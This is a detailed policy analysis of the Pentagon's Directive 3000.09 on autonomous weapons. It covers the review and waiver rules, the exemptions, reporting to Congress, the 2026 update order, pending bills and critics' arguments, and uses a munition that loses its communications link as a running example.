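Approval covers a weapon only within the scope of what officials reviewed. The 2023 text lists five kinds of change that can take a weapon outside that scope: changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets, or expected enemy countermeasures. If the change is substantial enough, the weapon needs both reviews again. The 2012 text had no such list, and Scharre calls the addition "particularly consequential".

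Suppose officials approve the radar-hunting munition from the earlier examples on the assumption that an enemy can jam its data link but not its satellite navigation. If the enemy then builds a jammer that blocks both, a version meant to face that jammer may need a new review, even if its target-recognition software is the same. An update that lets the munition search for twice as long without a link might also need one. It would be much easier to judge whether a change needs a new review if the original approval stated the expected jamming and the longest permitted time out of contact, but the directive doesn't require this.

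Machine-learning software raises a similar problem because its developers have to retrain it as the battlefield changes. Allen, writing for CSIS in 2022, warned that repeating the review after every update could make an already formidable barrier insurmountable. Allen suggested that officials instead approve the process for retraining and testing the software, and specify which new features would require another review.

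The 2023 text doesn't mention retraining, though the word "substantially" presumably exempts routine updates from another review. Retraining the munition to recognise familiar radars more reliably probably wouldn't require one, but training it to attack vehicles as well probably would, because that changes its target set.

A weapon that has never been through the senior review must go through it if a modification makes the weapon autonomous, unless an exemption applies. Kahn notes that this holds even if the original weapon has been in service for years.

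### What the reviewers check

The 2023 text gives the officials seven things to verify at each stage.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Equipment, tactics and training have demonstrably allowed it |
| Time, area and termination | The weapon is designed to keep to its limits, or else to stop or obtain operator input | No separate item |
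| Risks to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for them | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards and monitoring are in place |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests assess the weapon in realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Training and doctrine | No separate item | Both are adequate and in use |
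| Controls and displays | No separate item | Operators can understand them and have clear procedures for deactivation |
| AI ethical principles | Plans are in place to follow them | The weapon's use will be consistent with them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review completed | Full legal review completed |

The 2012 lists had five items for the review before development and six for the review before fielding. They lacked the rows on non-targets and AI principles, and their item on time and termination did not mention area.

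The check on time, area and termination is the most relevant to lost contact, but it appears only in the list for the review before formal development, when the weapon may be little more than a design and some prototypes. At that review, the designers might promise a separate timer that will disarm the munition after 40 minutes. Three years later, engineers might remove the timer to save weight and give its job to the flight software. The second list does not specifically direct officials to ask what happened to the timer.

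The munition still has to meet the termination requirement at fielding, because the directive's general policy requires testing and training to provide sufficient confidence that the finished weapon keeps to its limits. The senior officials don't have to verify this separately, but they might find out whether the munition meets the requirement anyway, because they have to consider test results and safeguards against failure.

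The 2012 lists had the same gap, which probably carried over into the 2023 text. The omission may reflect a view that termination is a design question that later testing would cover. But both versions repeat the checks on human judgment, failures, testing and law at the second stage, and termination depends as much on how the finished weapon behaves as those checks do.

The gap matters most for a weapon bought ready-made. If it needs only the second review, senior officials might never specifically check what it does when it can't finish an engagement within its limits. Any programme would be wise to bring its lost-link test results to the second review, and the officials to ask for them.

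Several other checks bear on lost contact. To account for risks to non-targets, reviewers should ask what protects civilians who enter the search area after the link fails. The monitoring required before fielding should detect changes in the operating environment, such as a new enemy jammer. Quick reprogramming would help engineers correct munitions still in storage, but not those already in the air and out of contact.

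### Four exemptions instead of three

The 2012 text exempted three groups of weapons from senior review. The 2023 text has four exemptions.

| Type of weapon | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Exempt, subject to the lost-communications rule on unmanned platforms | Exempt if they have no intended autonomous mode |
| Supervised weapons defending bases and crewed platforms | Exempt against sudden or massed attacks | Exempt against the same attacks, and may defend over a network from another location |
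| Supervised weapons defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not exempt | Exempt, without the limit to sudden or massed attacks |
| Autonomous weapons using non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment | Exempt | Exempt |

The exemptions for supervised weapons do not cover weapons that select people as targets. All exempt weapons still need the Pentagon's ordinary approvals and legal review, and must meet the directive's design and testing rules.

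The new exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles seems to be the broadest of those for supervised weapons. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be described as defending it. He gave the example of a robotic dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them as long as it did not target humans, though tanks usually have humans inside.

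Kallenborn may be reading the exemption too broadly. A robot sent out to hunt tanks is attacking, whatever its makers call it, and the exemption also requires an operator to supervise the weapon. But the text doesn't require the enemy to attack first, and it sets no limit on how far the target can be from the robot.

The non-lethal exemption is the only one that covers unsupervised autonomous weapons. A drone that jams enemy radars could therefore lose contact with its operator, then choose and jam another radar, without having needed senior review. Jamming is much less dangerous than firing a missile at the radar, but jamming the wrong radar could still endanger aircraft that rely on it.

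### When the link fails on a supervised weapon

A weapon that defends a base can be exempt from the senior review because an operator supervises it over a network, but an enemy may be able to cut that network. Breaking Defense concluded that under the 2023 text the weapon may still fire if the network fails and nobody is on site. This could save lives if the enemy jams the network just before a missile attack, but it could also kill people if the weapon fires in error, as Patriot air-defence launchers did in 2003.

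The directive does not expressly permit an exempt weapon to keep firing after losing contact with its operator. The argument for Breaking Defense's reading is that the exemptions depend on a weapon's intended use, which the programme has to document before fielding. A link that breaks during an attack doesn't change that intended use, so the weapon would not then need senior review.

The counterargument relies on the stricter reading of "operator-supervised", under which a weapon never qualified for the exemption if operators can stop it only through a link the enemy can jam. To qualify under that reading, a remote launcher would need a backup, such as a second link that the same jammer can't block.

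The exemption would still have some use under that reading, since militaries can build networks with several independent links. An automatic stop might not literally satisfy the exemption, because the definition refers to intervention by operators. But the stop would prevent the weapon from starting new attacks while nobody could supervise it.

An enemy could also exploit an automatic stop by jamming the link. Suppose a launcher 15 km from its base stops firing ten seconds after losing contact. A cruise missile travelling at 250 metres per second covers 15 km in one minute, so the enemy might need to jam the link for little more than a minute to get the missile past the launcher. If the launcher instead kept firing for an hour after losing contact, it would endanger every friendly aircraft it misidentified during that hour.

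A compromise would be to let the launcher fire for only a few minutes after losing contact, and only at fast objects heading towards the base. The directive allows the commander and operator to set such limits but doesn't require them to. A programme relying on the exemption would benefit from recording how operators can stop the weapon without using its main link.

### Taking two drones through the flow chart

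The 2023 text includes a flow chart to help programmes work out whether they need senior review. An armed drone might have a remote pilot who selects every target. If its link fails, it can finish an attack the pilot has already ordered, but otherwise it flies home.

The first question on the chart is whether an earlier senior review already covers the weapon or the weapon is "only intended to be used" as a semi-autonomous one. This drone meets the second condition, so it goes straight to the ordinary acquisition process. The programme should document the exemption twice but doesn't need the three officials' approval.

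Now suppose the designers add a mode that searches for new targets and attacks them after the drone loses contact.

1. No earlier review covers the drone, and it is no longer only semi-autonomous. The programme might argue that the new mode is just a backup for a drone whose pilot normally selects every target. But the directive expressly requires review of weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, unless another exemption applies.
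2. The next question is whether the drone is a supervised weapon defending people at a base or on a crewed platform. It isn't, because it attacks targets elsewhere and nobody supervises it in this mode.
3. The chart then asks about supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The programme might claim that the drone attacks air-defence radars to protect itself. This should fail too, because the new mode operates only when the operator has lost contact.
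4. The last exemption is for weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force. The drone carries explosives, so it doesn't qualify.

The drone therefore needs senior review. Before formal development, the three officials would have to verify, among other things, that it would keep its search within the commander's and operator's limits. If they approved it, the programme could develop the drone and return for the second review before fielding it. If they rejected it, the programme could not develop or field it, according to the chart.

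The result would be the same if the first drone were already in service and engineers added the new mode through a software update. The timing of the first review is less clear, because a small update may not have a preliminary design review to mark the start of formal development. The second review would still have to come before the military put the updated drone into operational use.

If a drone has the software for an autonomous mode but its operators have orders never to use it, the answer to the first question on the chart could still be yes, because that question concerns intended use. A commander who later wanted to switch on the autonomous mode would need specific approval, but might request it in the middle of a war, when there would be strong pressure to grant it quickly.

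### What is known about actual reviews

The Pentagon has not publicly identified any weapon that has gone through the senior review, and until 2022 officials indicated that none had. A spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had needed one. Human Rights Watch cites a Congressional Research Service report from the same year that also reported no known completed review. Before the 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

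Officials became less forthcoming after the revision. At a briefing on 30 January 2023, the Pentagon told campaigners that it couldn't comment on specific weapons, according to Mary Wareham, who attended as the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Over the following months, DefenseScoop repeatedly asked whether the Pentagon had assessed or approved any autonomous weapons. In September, a Pentagon spokesperson again declined to discuss specific weapons and gave no reason.

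That August, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop, "We have started that process," and added that it was "not unclassified". Reviews may have begun by mid-2023, though the expert could have meant preparatory work. The remark doesn't show that anybody approved a weapon.

The Congressional Research Service has also become more cautious in its briefings for Congress. In September 2022 it wrote that the United States did not currently have lethal autonomous weapons. By January 2025 it wrote that the country was "not known to" have them. In March 2026 it wrote only that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the country was developing or had developed them. The changes in wording could equally reflect new weapons or officials' silence.

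In 2023, Deputy Secretary Hicks cited the Phalanx as an example of autonomy that the military had fielded for decades. That is hard to reconcile with a defence official's claim to NOTUS in June 2026 that a human operator had always been in the loop.

Tan wrote in July 2026 that no reports showed the US military authorising offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but that the Pentagon had not directly denied deploying them. Tan also mentioned Project Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis and could eventually produce such a weapon. Congress now requires annual reports on approvals and deployments, so some legislators may know more than the public.

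### An obstacle or a green light

Allen considered the original review process very demanding. A programme had to meet 11 requirements and obtain the signatures of two under secretaries and the country's top military officer. Allen thought the best evidence of the difficulty was that "no DOD organization has even tried". Kahn similarly reports that some department leaders treated the review as a "de-facto bureaucratic barricade".

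The lack of attempts is weaker evidence than Allen suggests. Breaking Defense pointed out that the 2019 statement could mean either that no programme had met the conditions for review or that some had received waivers. The most advanced autonomous projects were also still experiments in early 2023 and had not reached the stage at which the review begins. These included the Air Force's uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's Sea Hunter ship. Some teams may have avoided autonomous designs because they feared the review, but nobody has published a count.

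Others see the revised directive as making it easier to field autonomous weapons. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that it was meant to give "a green light" to commanders and project managers, who could now see what they had to do. Scharre said it put in place "the mechanics to actually execute" the reviews. Wareham agreed that it made development easier but criticized it for this, calling the directive "not a policy of self-restraint". Horowitz acknowledged at the time that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon.

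The 2023 revision made the review process easier to use without obviously lowering its standards. It gave programmes an office to contact and a group to advise them, but the two checklists grew from 11 items to 14. The wider exemptions loosened control more, because some supervised weapons no longer need the review.

The review can still influence the design of a drone that may lose contact. A team that makes its drone fly home, or finish only attacks that the pilot has ordered, needs no senior approval. If the team wants the drone to find new targets on its own, it needs three officials to agree on two occasions. A team that saw a real military need might accept a delay of a few weeks, but a delay of two years would probably discourage it. The directive sets no time limit for the review, and the Pentagon has not published how long any review took.

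## Waivers, reports to Congress and the rewrite ordered in 2026

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report each waiver, and in June 2026 the President ordered an update of the whole directive.

### The waiver for urgent military need

The 2023 version of the directive covers waivers in a single sentence. Four officials may request one: the Under Secretaries for Policy, for Acquisition and Sustainment, and for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Only the Deputy Secretary of Defense can grant it. A commander or programme manager who wants a waiver therefore has to persuade one of the four to request it.

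As the directive is written, a waiver is much easier to obtain than an approval, which requires three officials to agree at each stage. One official can request a waiver even if the other reviewers object, and the text does not rule out a request after they have rejected the weapon. The directive does not define "urgent military need", require written reasons or limit how long a waiver lasts.

The waiver provision covers "the requirements in this section and Paragraph 1.2.c" and mentions no other part of the directive. "This section" is Section 4, which contains the review checklists, and Paragraph 1.2.c makes approval compulsory.

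| Requirement | After a full waiver |
|---|---|
| Approval by three officials before formal development and before fielding | Lifted |
| Senior officials' check on time, area and termination | Lifted |
| Termination requirement itself (1.2.a) | Still applies |
| Testing and retesting (Section 3) | Still applies |
| Legal review by the service or agency (2.9.c) | Still applies |
| Commanders' duty to use the weapon as its design, testing and training allow (2.12.a) | Still applies |

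Suppose a war begins while the radar-hunting munition from the earlier examples is still in development, and the Pentagon wants to use it within weeks. A waiver would let the military field it without senior approval. The munition would still have to stop or obtain operator input if it couldn't finish an engagement within its 40 minutes and its box, and engineers would still have to test whether it did. But no senior official would have to look at the results, so compliance would depend largely on the service that wanted the munition quickly.

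Officials check termination in the review before formal development. If the waiver came after the munition had passed that review, they would at least have verified the design, but if it came earlier, they might never consider what the munition does without a link.

The directive requires combatant commanders to ensure that nobody uses a weapon outside the exemptions "without specific approval in accordance with Paragraph 1.2.c", and the waiver sentence doesn't mention that duty. If the text is read literally, a commander could receive a weapon under a waiver and still not be allowed to use it. That would defeat the purpose of the waiver, so the Deputy Secretary's decision to grant it presumably counts as the approval.

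The Deputy Secretary also signs the directive, and could presumably relax the termination requirement by amending it. But the Pentagon would have to explain that change to Congress separately.

### What the Pentagon has to report

Three annual defence authorisation acts require the Pentagon to report on the directive to the congressional defence committees (the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers). *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), describes the requirements as a series in which each act builds on the last.

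| Act | What the committees receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | A briefing on any change to the directive, with the reasons for it | Within 30 days of the change |
| Fiscal 2025, section 1066 | Lists of lethal autonomous weapons that officials have approved, excused from review by waiver, not yet finished reviewing, or not approved | By 31 December 2025, then annually until the end of 2029 |
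| Fiscal 2026, section 1061 | Written notice of each waiver, with its rationale, a description of the weapon and the expected duration | Within 30 days of the waiver |

The first annual report had to cover "all relevant time periods", and the Secretary of Defense decides which periods are relevant, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, an entry in a database of AI laws. Unless the Secretary excluded some periods, the committees should have learned from the report whether the Pentagon had ever granted a waiver, which the Pentagon's public statements since 2019 have left unclear. The reports must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, and the section does not require anyone to publish them.

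Section 1066 covers "lethal autonomous weapon systems", a term that neither the section nor the directive defines, so the Pentagon might dispute whether a munition aimed at unmanned radars belongs on the lists. The lists will omit weapons that are exempt from review, so a legislator who relied on the report would not learn about a semi-autonomous drone whose unused software could pick new targets after the drone lost its link.

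Section 1061 is broader because it applies to "any waiver" under the directive "or any successor directive", according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*. It has no expiry date. It also expanded the annual reports, which must now list weapons that have received a waiver of "any legal review". Congress may have worried about losing legal reviews in an emergency, although the 2023 waiver sentence does not affect the services' own duty to carry them out.

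The notice comes after the waiver, so it can't prevent the weapon's first use. A unit launching 20 munitions a day from the day of the waiver could launch 600 before the notice was due. The notice doesn't have to describe what the weapon does when it loses contact, though committee staff could ask.

Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the Pentagon has to give the expected duration of a waiver but doesn't have to tell the committees if it later extends the waiver, or send updates on one with no end date. Each annual report after the first covers only the period since the previous one, so a waiver granted in 2026 might not appear in the reports for 2027 and 2028 even if it remained in force. They suggest requiring a notice of each extension and regular updates on open-ended waivers. Providing these would take the Pentagon little effort.

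The reporting rules also depend on the directive requiring a senior review. If a new version abolished that review, there would be no waivers to report, and the list of weapons approved by senior officials might stop growing. The main warning for Congress would then be the briefing that the fiscal 2024 act requires after any change to the directive.

### The memorandum of June 2026

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. The memorandum gives the Secretary of War, the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. It also requires a review every year afterwards, citing the "rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". The Pentagon had taken more than ten years to replace the directive's 2012 version.

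The memorandum does not amend the directive, but it sets policies that the update must follow, and these are in tension. Agencies must speed up their use of AI by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and the senior review is an obvious candidate for removal. They must also ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

A strict reading of the White House definition of controllability would rule out many weapons that fight out of contact with their operators, because the definition requires an ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". But it doesn't specify who has to do the monitoring or how quickly, so the drafters of the update have at least two ways to accommodate such weapons.

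They could let software take the corrective action. A timer that disarms the munition at minute 40 would then help satisfy the definition without a link to the operator, though it could not correct a mistaken identification.

Alternatively, they could require people to monitor results after each mission and correct the software before the next one. People would need evidence of what the weapon did. A reusable drone can bring its records home, but a loitering munition destroys them when it attacks. Either the munition would have to transmit a picture of its target just before impact, which a jammer might block, or another aircraft would have to watch the strike. A commander might never learn what a jammed munition hit, so any mistake could happen again on the next launch.

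The definition of robustness favours weapons that keep working, because it refers to maintaining "a level of performance under a variety of circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions". A munition that kept searching for radars after its link failed would be more robust in this sense than one that stopped, but harder to control. The time and area limits in the 2023 text are a reasonable compromise because they let the munition continue, but not indefinitely.

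The update must also promote AI systems that "respect the chain of command". This could matter for the cancelled mission described earlier, in which the munition attacked because the cancellation never reached it. The Pentagon could argue that the munition followed the last valid order it received. A stricter version of the directive might make permission to attack expire unless the operator renewed it.

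Some of the detail may stay secret, because the memorandum calls for a classified annex within the same 90 days. It also gives defence and intelligence officials 120 days to send the White House standard methods for testing AI. The White House will review these methods before any publication. They could affect how engineers test a weapon's behaviour under jamming even if the directive's own testing rules stay the same.

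### Senator Gallego's questions

In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He credited the 2023 text with ensuring that weapons are "geographically delimited in use" and "allow for termination", and asked for answers to six questions by 26 June.

Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, how the department was balancing speed against the risk of enemy manipulation, and what protected civilians in countries that host American forces. He also asked whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon drone organisation, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

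Gallego asked whether the department had assessed the risk that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident with an American weapon. If the weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases or airspace to American forces, which would help the enemy far more than the loss of one weapon would.

A weapon out of contact would be a good target for such a plan. An enemy could jam the munition's link and feed it a false position, so that it searched outside its permitted area while its software placed it inside, and the operator could not intervene. The 2023 rule on area limits helps only if the munition can detect the false signal, so testing against spoofing is particularly important for weapons near an ally's towns. None of the six questions mentions lost communications directly, but a full answer to the one about enemy manipulation would have to cover them.

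### Has the Pentagon issued an update?

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. The Pentagon appears to have published no updated directive by that date or in the three months since. It may have missed the deadline or finished a text without releasing it. Nobody outside the government can sue over a late update, because the memorandum creates no rights that they could enforce in court.

Designers therefore still have to work from the 2023 text, including its termination requirement and four exemptions. A team whose weapon will enter formal development in 2027 would be wise to keep the evidence it would need under a stricter rule, such as records of every lost-link test, since it will lose little by doing so if the update is looser.

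### The bills for fiscal 2027

Congress could also put rules on autonomous weapons into law through the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027. The House and Senate armed services committees have approved very different provisions.

The House committee's text would give the Pentagon a year from enactment to update its policy. Basumallik and colleagues report that the new policy would have to preserve "existing human command responsibility for the use of force". It would also need procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating an attack. These procedures would help establish who was accountable when a munition attacked out of contact, but they would not necessarily restrict what the munition could do. It might also be hard to name the person responsible for terminating an attack if nobody could contact the munition.

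The Senate committee's text is much more detailed. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would write the existing senior review into law and require weapons to:

- allow supervision by human operators
- include methods for intervention or termination
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- supply adequate monitoring data
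- keep records of target selection data and logic

If these requirements applied at every moment of a mission, they would prohibit the radar-hunting munition from attacking once its link failed. The committee probably does not intend that, since it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The requirements more likely cover what a weapon must be able to do when its link works. In that case, they would add little protection under jamming. It would be better for the final text to state which reading applies.

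Two other parts of the Senate committee's text could be useful in either case. One would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If a jammed drone left its assigned area and crashed in an empty field, the record could help engineers prevent a worse accident. The other would make the Pentagon's testing office responsible for ensuring that weapons work as expected against enemies that adapt, although the Arms Control Association notes that the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

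The committee's text does not directly address waivers, and Basumallik and colleagues say it is unclear whether the existing waiver would survive. The Deputy Secretary can waive a rule that the Pentagon made for itself, but would generally need permission from Congress to waive a statute. A bill that wrote the review into law without an emergency exception might prevent the Pentagon from fielding a weapon quickly in a war, so Congress would do better to include a narrow exception with a time limit.

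Neither version seems to have become law. On 14 July, a motion to begin debate on the Senate version got 50 of the 60 votes it needed, with 46 against, according to the legislative news site Legis1. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The obstacles were unrelated to the rules on autonomous weapons. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that Democrats in both chambers opposed the legislation because of the war in Iran. The House had also arranged to attach a contentious bill on voter identification before sending its version to the Senate.

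The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, published in early August, recorded no further steps towards a Senate debate. In mid-November, *Defense, 2027*, a summary from the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republican members, still cited the authorisation act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784. No compromise text appears to be public as of early December. Congress normally passes this act every year, so one may follow, but its provisions could differ a good deal from both committees' versions.

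### A bill to restore the rule on lost communications

Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill on 8 June that would bring back something close to the 2012 rule. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) includes a "degraded communications safeguard" for any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that is, or is part of, an unmanned platform. If communications degrade or fail, the weapon must not select and engage targets that an authorised human operator has not previously selected.

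Schiff's version is much broader than the 2012 rule, which applied only to semi-autonomous weapons. It could bar a fully autonomous drone from continuing its search under jamming, but it would not cover weapons mounted on crewed ships and aircraft. The bill also does not define "unmanned platform", so it is again uncertain whether a loitering munition counts as one.

The wording is also unclear. It lists "individual targets" and "specific target groups" but also "general classes or specific types of targets" among the things an operator must have selected. If an operator has selected a type of radar, the munition might be allowed to attack any radar of that type after losing contact. But nobody has selected the individual radar it finds, which seems to rule out the attack. The looser reading would permit much of what the directive already permits, while the stricter one would give the safeguard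 a real effect on autonomous weapons.

A rule triggered by lost communications could also encourage designers to leave out the communications link, because the rule wouldn't apply to a weapon without one. The bill mostly closes this loophole for weapons that use AI to choose or engage targets, because it requires them to give operators feedback "in real time or near-real time". But a jammed munition can't provide that feedback either, so the requirement could be read as another ban on fighting out of contact.

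Schiff's bill would tighten the termination requirement too. The 2023 text lets a weapon with a working link obtain operator input and continue. Under the bill, a weapon that couldn't complete an engagement within its limits would have to stop until both an operator and a commander had evaluated the situation. In the earlier example of a truck-mounted radar that leaves the box, the operator could no longer approve the pursuit alone.

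Schiff's bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, which based its own text mainly on a bill from Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The Arms Control Association's account of the committee's text mentions no equivalent safeguard. Engineers could test Schiff's safeguard by cutting the link, as they could with the 2012 rule, but an enemy with a jammer could stop the weapon from attacking anything new.

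### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command and is meant to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). The announcement does not appear to change who approves autonomous weapons.

The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November with a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon plans to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of December and to send the President its choice of commander by 7 January. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, without legislation the defence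 secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", and the Pentagon is also seeking powers for it to acquire weapons. Those powers could later affect the approval process. A Senate proposal for a similar command would include special authority over testing and limited authority to buy equipment, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026).

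Special Operations Command is the only combatant command that submits weapons for senior review under the 2023 text. The others mainly use weapons developed elsewhere. If the new command developed its own drones, the Pentagon would need to decide who submitted those that required review. The requirement would still apply because the directive covers every combatant command.

Testing may be the more practical concern. The new command would be under pressure to field many cheap drones, and special testing powers could let it decide for itself how much lost-link testing they needed. The directive's testing rules apply whichever organisation buys the weapon, but the commander would have a strong interest in finishing the tests quickly.

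## Whether the directive leaves too much latitude

Directive 3000.09 does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, even one that picks out and attacks people while out of contact with its operator. Critics think this leaves the Pentagon far too much freedom. Defenders reply that the law of war already forbids the worst uses, and that a strict rule on lost contact would help any enemy that is good at jamming communications.

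### A drone that hunts people

Suppose the Army wants a drone that attacks anyone carrying a rifle. A commander sends it to a 10 by 10 km area with a 40-minute limit. Jamming cuts its link on the way, so it searches the area alone. It finds a shepherd who carries a rifle to protect the flock from wolves.

A drone designed to choose and kill people after losing contact with its operators would need senior review, because the 2023 directive's exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only attacks on equipment. If officials approved the drone at both review stages, or the Deputy Secretary granted a waiver, the directive would allow its use. Its own commanders would have set its limits, and the same department would have tested it and reviewed its legality.

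Human Rights Watch made several of these points in 2023. It would ban all autonomous weapons that target people, and any weapon that by its nature selects and engages targets without "meaningful human control". It also objected to the 2023 text's statement that minimising failures doesn't mean "never engaging targets", arguing that never engaging may be the right answer for a weapon that targets people.

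Horowitz, whose office wrote the 2023 text, relies on the legal review, which a weapon would fail if nobody could use it in compliance with the law of war. The rifle-hunting drone ought to fail in any country where civilians carry rifles, because the law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. Horowitz also finds it easier to imagine a weapon that reliably recognises ships or aircraft than one that judges whether a person is a combatant.

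The two sides agree that weapons aimed at people are the hardest to justify. They disagree about whether to ban them in advance or trust reviewers to reject the bad ones. Allen, writing for CSIS in 2022, saw it as a strength that the policy leaves room for new types of weapon if technology improves or an enemy fields them first. That is a reasonable argument against a permanent treaty, but a weaker one against a ban inside the directive, because the Deputy Secretary could lift such a ban by signing a new version.

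### What "appropriate" rules out

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but never defines "appropriate". Human Rights Watch complained that the text doesn't make clear what an appropriate level is or who decides.

The directive is deliberately vague because weapons and the places they are used differ so much. A missile might fly for two minutes towards an aircraft that the pilot who fired it has seen on radar, while a swarm of drones might spend an hour over a town. If the Pentagon required a person to approve every shot, ships' defensive guns would be too slow to stop a massed missile attack. Requiring only a commander's approval of the mission would be enough for the missile but probably not for the swarm.

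According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the phrase requires somebody to judge the conditions in which the weapon will be used and choose to send it, even if the weapon needs no further help after that. A weapon that activated itself would fail this test, but the rifle-hunting drone could pass it, since a commander looked at the box and decided to send the drone.

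Flexible wording lets the directive cover many different weapons, but that is no reason to leave the standard for each weapon open. The Pentagon could require every senior approval to state what level of human judgment is appropriate for that weapon, including how long it may search without contact and in what surroundings. The directive would remain flexible, and a commander who exceeded those limits would be breaking a definite rule.

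Scharre (2023) points out that the directive rules out weapons with no limits on time or area, and Human Rights Watch welcomed the new limit on area. These limits help against a weapon that wanders for weeks, but they would not protect the shepherd, who was inside the permitted area.

Some other complaints about wording are less persuasive. Human Rights Watch noticed that "shall" had become "will" throughout the 2023 text, which could suggest a weaker duty. A Pentagon official said the change only followed the department's style guide, which does include an instruction not to use "shall".

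Human Rights Watch also worried that the new definition of an unintended engagement covers force used against the wrong target but not other unintended harm, such as harm to civilians that results from damage to civilian infrastructure. The official replied that the Pentagon had meant to broaden the definition. The definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage, so it would probably cover a munition that destroyed its intended radar target but killed too many people nearby. It is less clear whether it would cover deaths a week later because the strike had cut power to a hospital.

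### Who checks the Pentagon

The Pentagon decides for itself whether a weapon needs review, whether it passes and whether urgent need justifies a waiver. It discloses very little about the results. Human Rights Watch asked for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers.

The 2023 revision loosened the waiver slightly. Under the 2012 text, a waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 text has no such exception, although a separate paragraph still requires the service responsible for the weapon to review its legality. The 2012 text also allowed two under secretaries "and" the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs to request a waiver, which may have meant that they had to ask together, whereas the 2023 text uses "or".

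Defenders answer that a commander remains accountable for each use of force, whatever the weapon does after launch. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes an example of this accountability when people are in contact. Ramos was leading a platoon of Army Rangers in a long mountain firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. Ramos authorised the platoon to fire, but it fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. When someone reported the mistake in a panicked radio call, Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own.

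The episode supports both sides of the argument. Defenders of the directive can point out that a trained soldier with working radios and plenty of information still made a mistake, so keeping a person in contact does not rule out errors. But Ramos learned of the mistake at once and could stop the shooting. A commander whose drone has lost its link may not learn what it hit for days, if ever, and other drones with the same fault may already be on their way.

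It can also be hard to establish who is to blame. In Tan's example, drones arrive to find that a tank formation has scattered, and they select individual tanks to attack. If their attack violated the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander would be responsible, having approved an attack on the formation rather than on the tanks the drones selected. Accountability is therefore a weaker safeguard than Horowitz's account implies when a weapon has lost contact with its operators, unless the weapon or something nearby records what happened.

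### Would binding law be better?

Staff at Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic reviewed the 2023 text with Human Rights Watch and concluded that it could facilitate the development of autonomous weapons and that the United States should support a new treaty. Horowitz more or less agrees that the directive could facilitate their development, but sees this as a good thing, and wants officials to stop believing in prohibitions that don't exist so that the military can adopt autonomy "with responsible speed".

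The case for binding law is that the Pentagon couldn't rewrite it alone, as it can the directive. The directive also covers only the Department of Defense, so it would not apply to an armed drone operated by the CIA. It allows weapons to be sold abroad, subject to the usual export procedures. A foreign buyer of the radar-hunting munition from the earlier examples could set its time limit to six hours instead of 40 minutes, and the directive would not bind that buyer's commanders.

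More than 70 countries supported a treaty by 2023, according to Human Rights Watch. But the clinic says ten countries that are investing heavily in these weapons, including the United States, China, Russia, Israel and Turkey, have consistently resisted negotiating a treaty. A treaty without these ten would restrict few of the militaries most likely to use the weapons, though it might still discourage some of them or make parts harder for them to buy. The United Nations had hoped for a binding agreement by 2026, but Tan reports that governments still disagree even about how to define the weapons.

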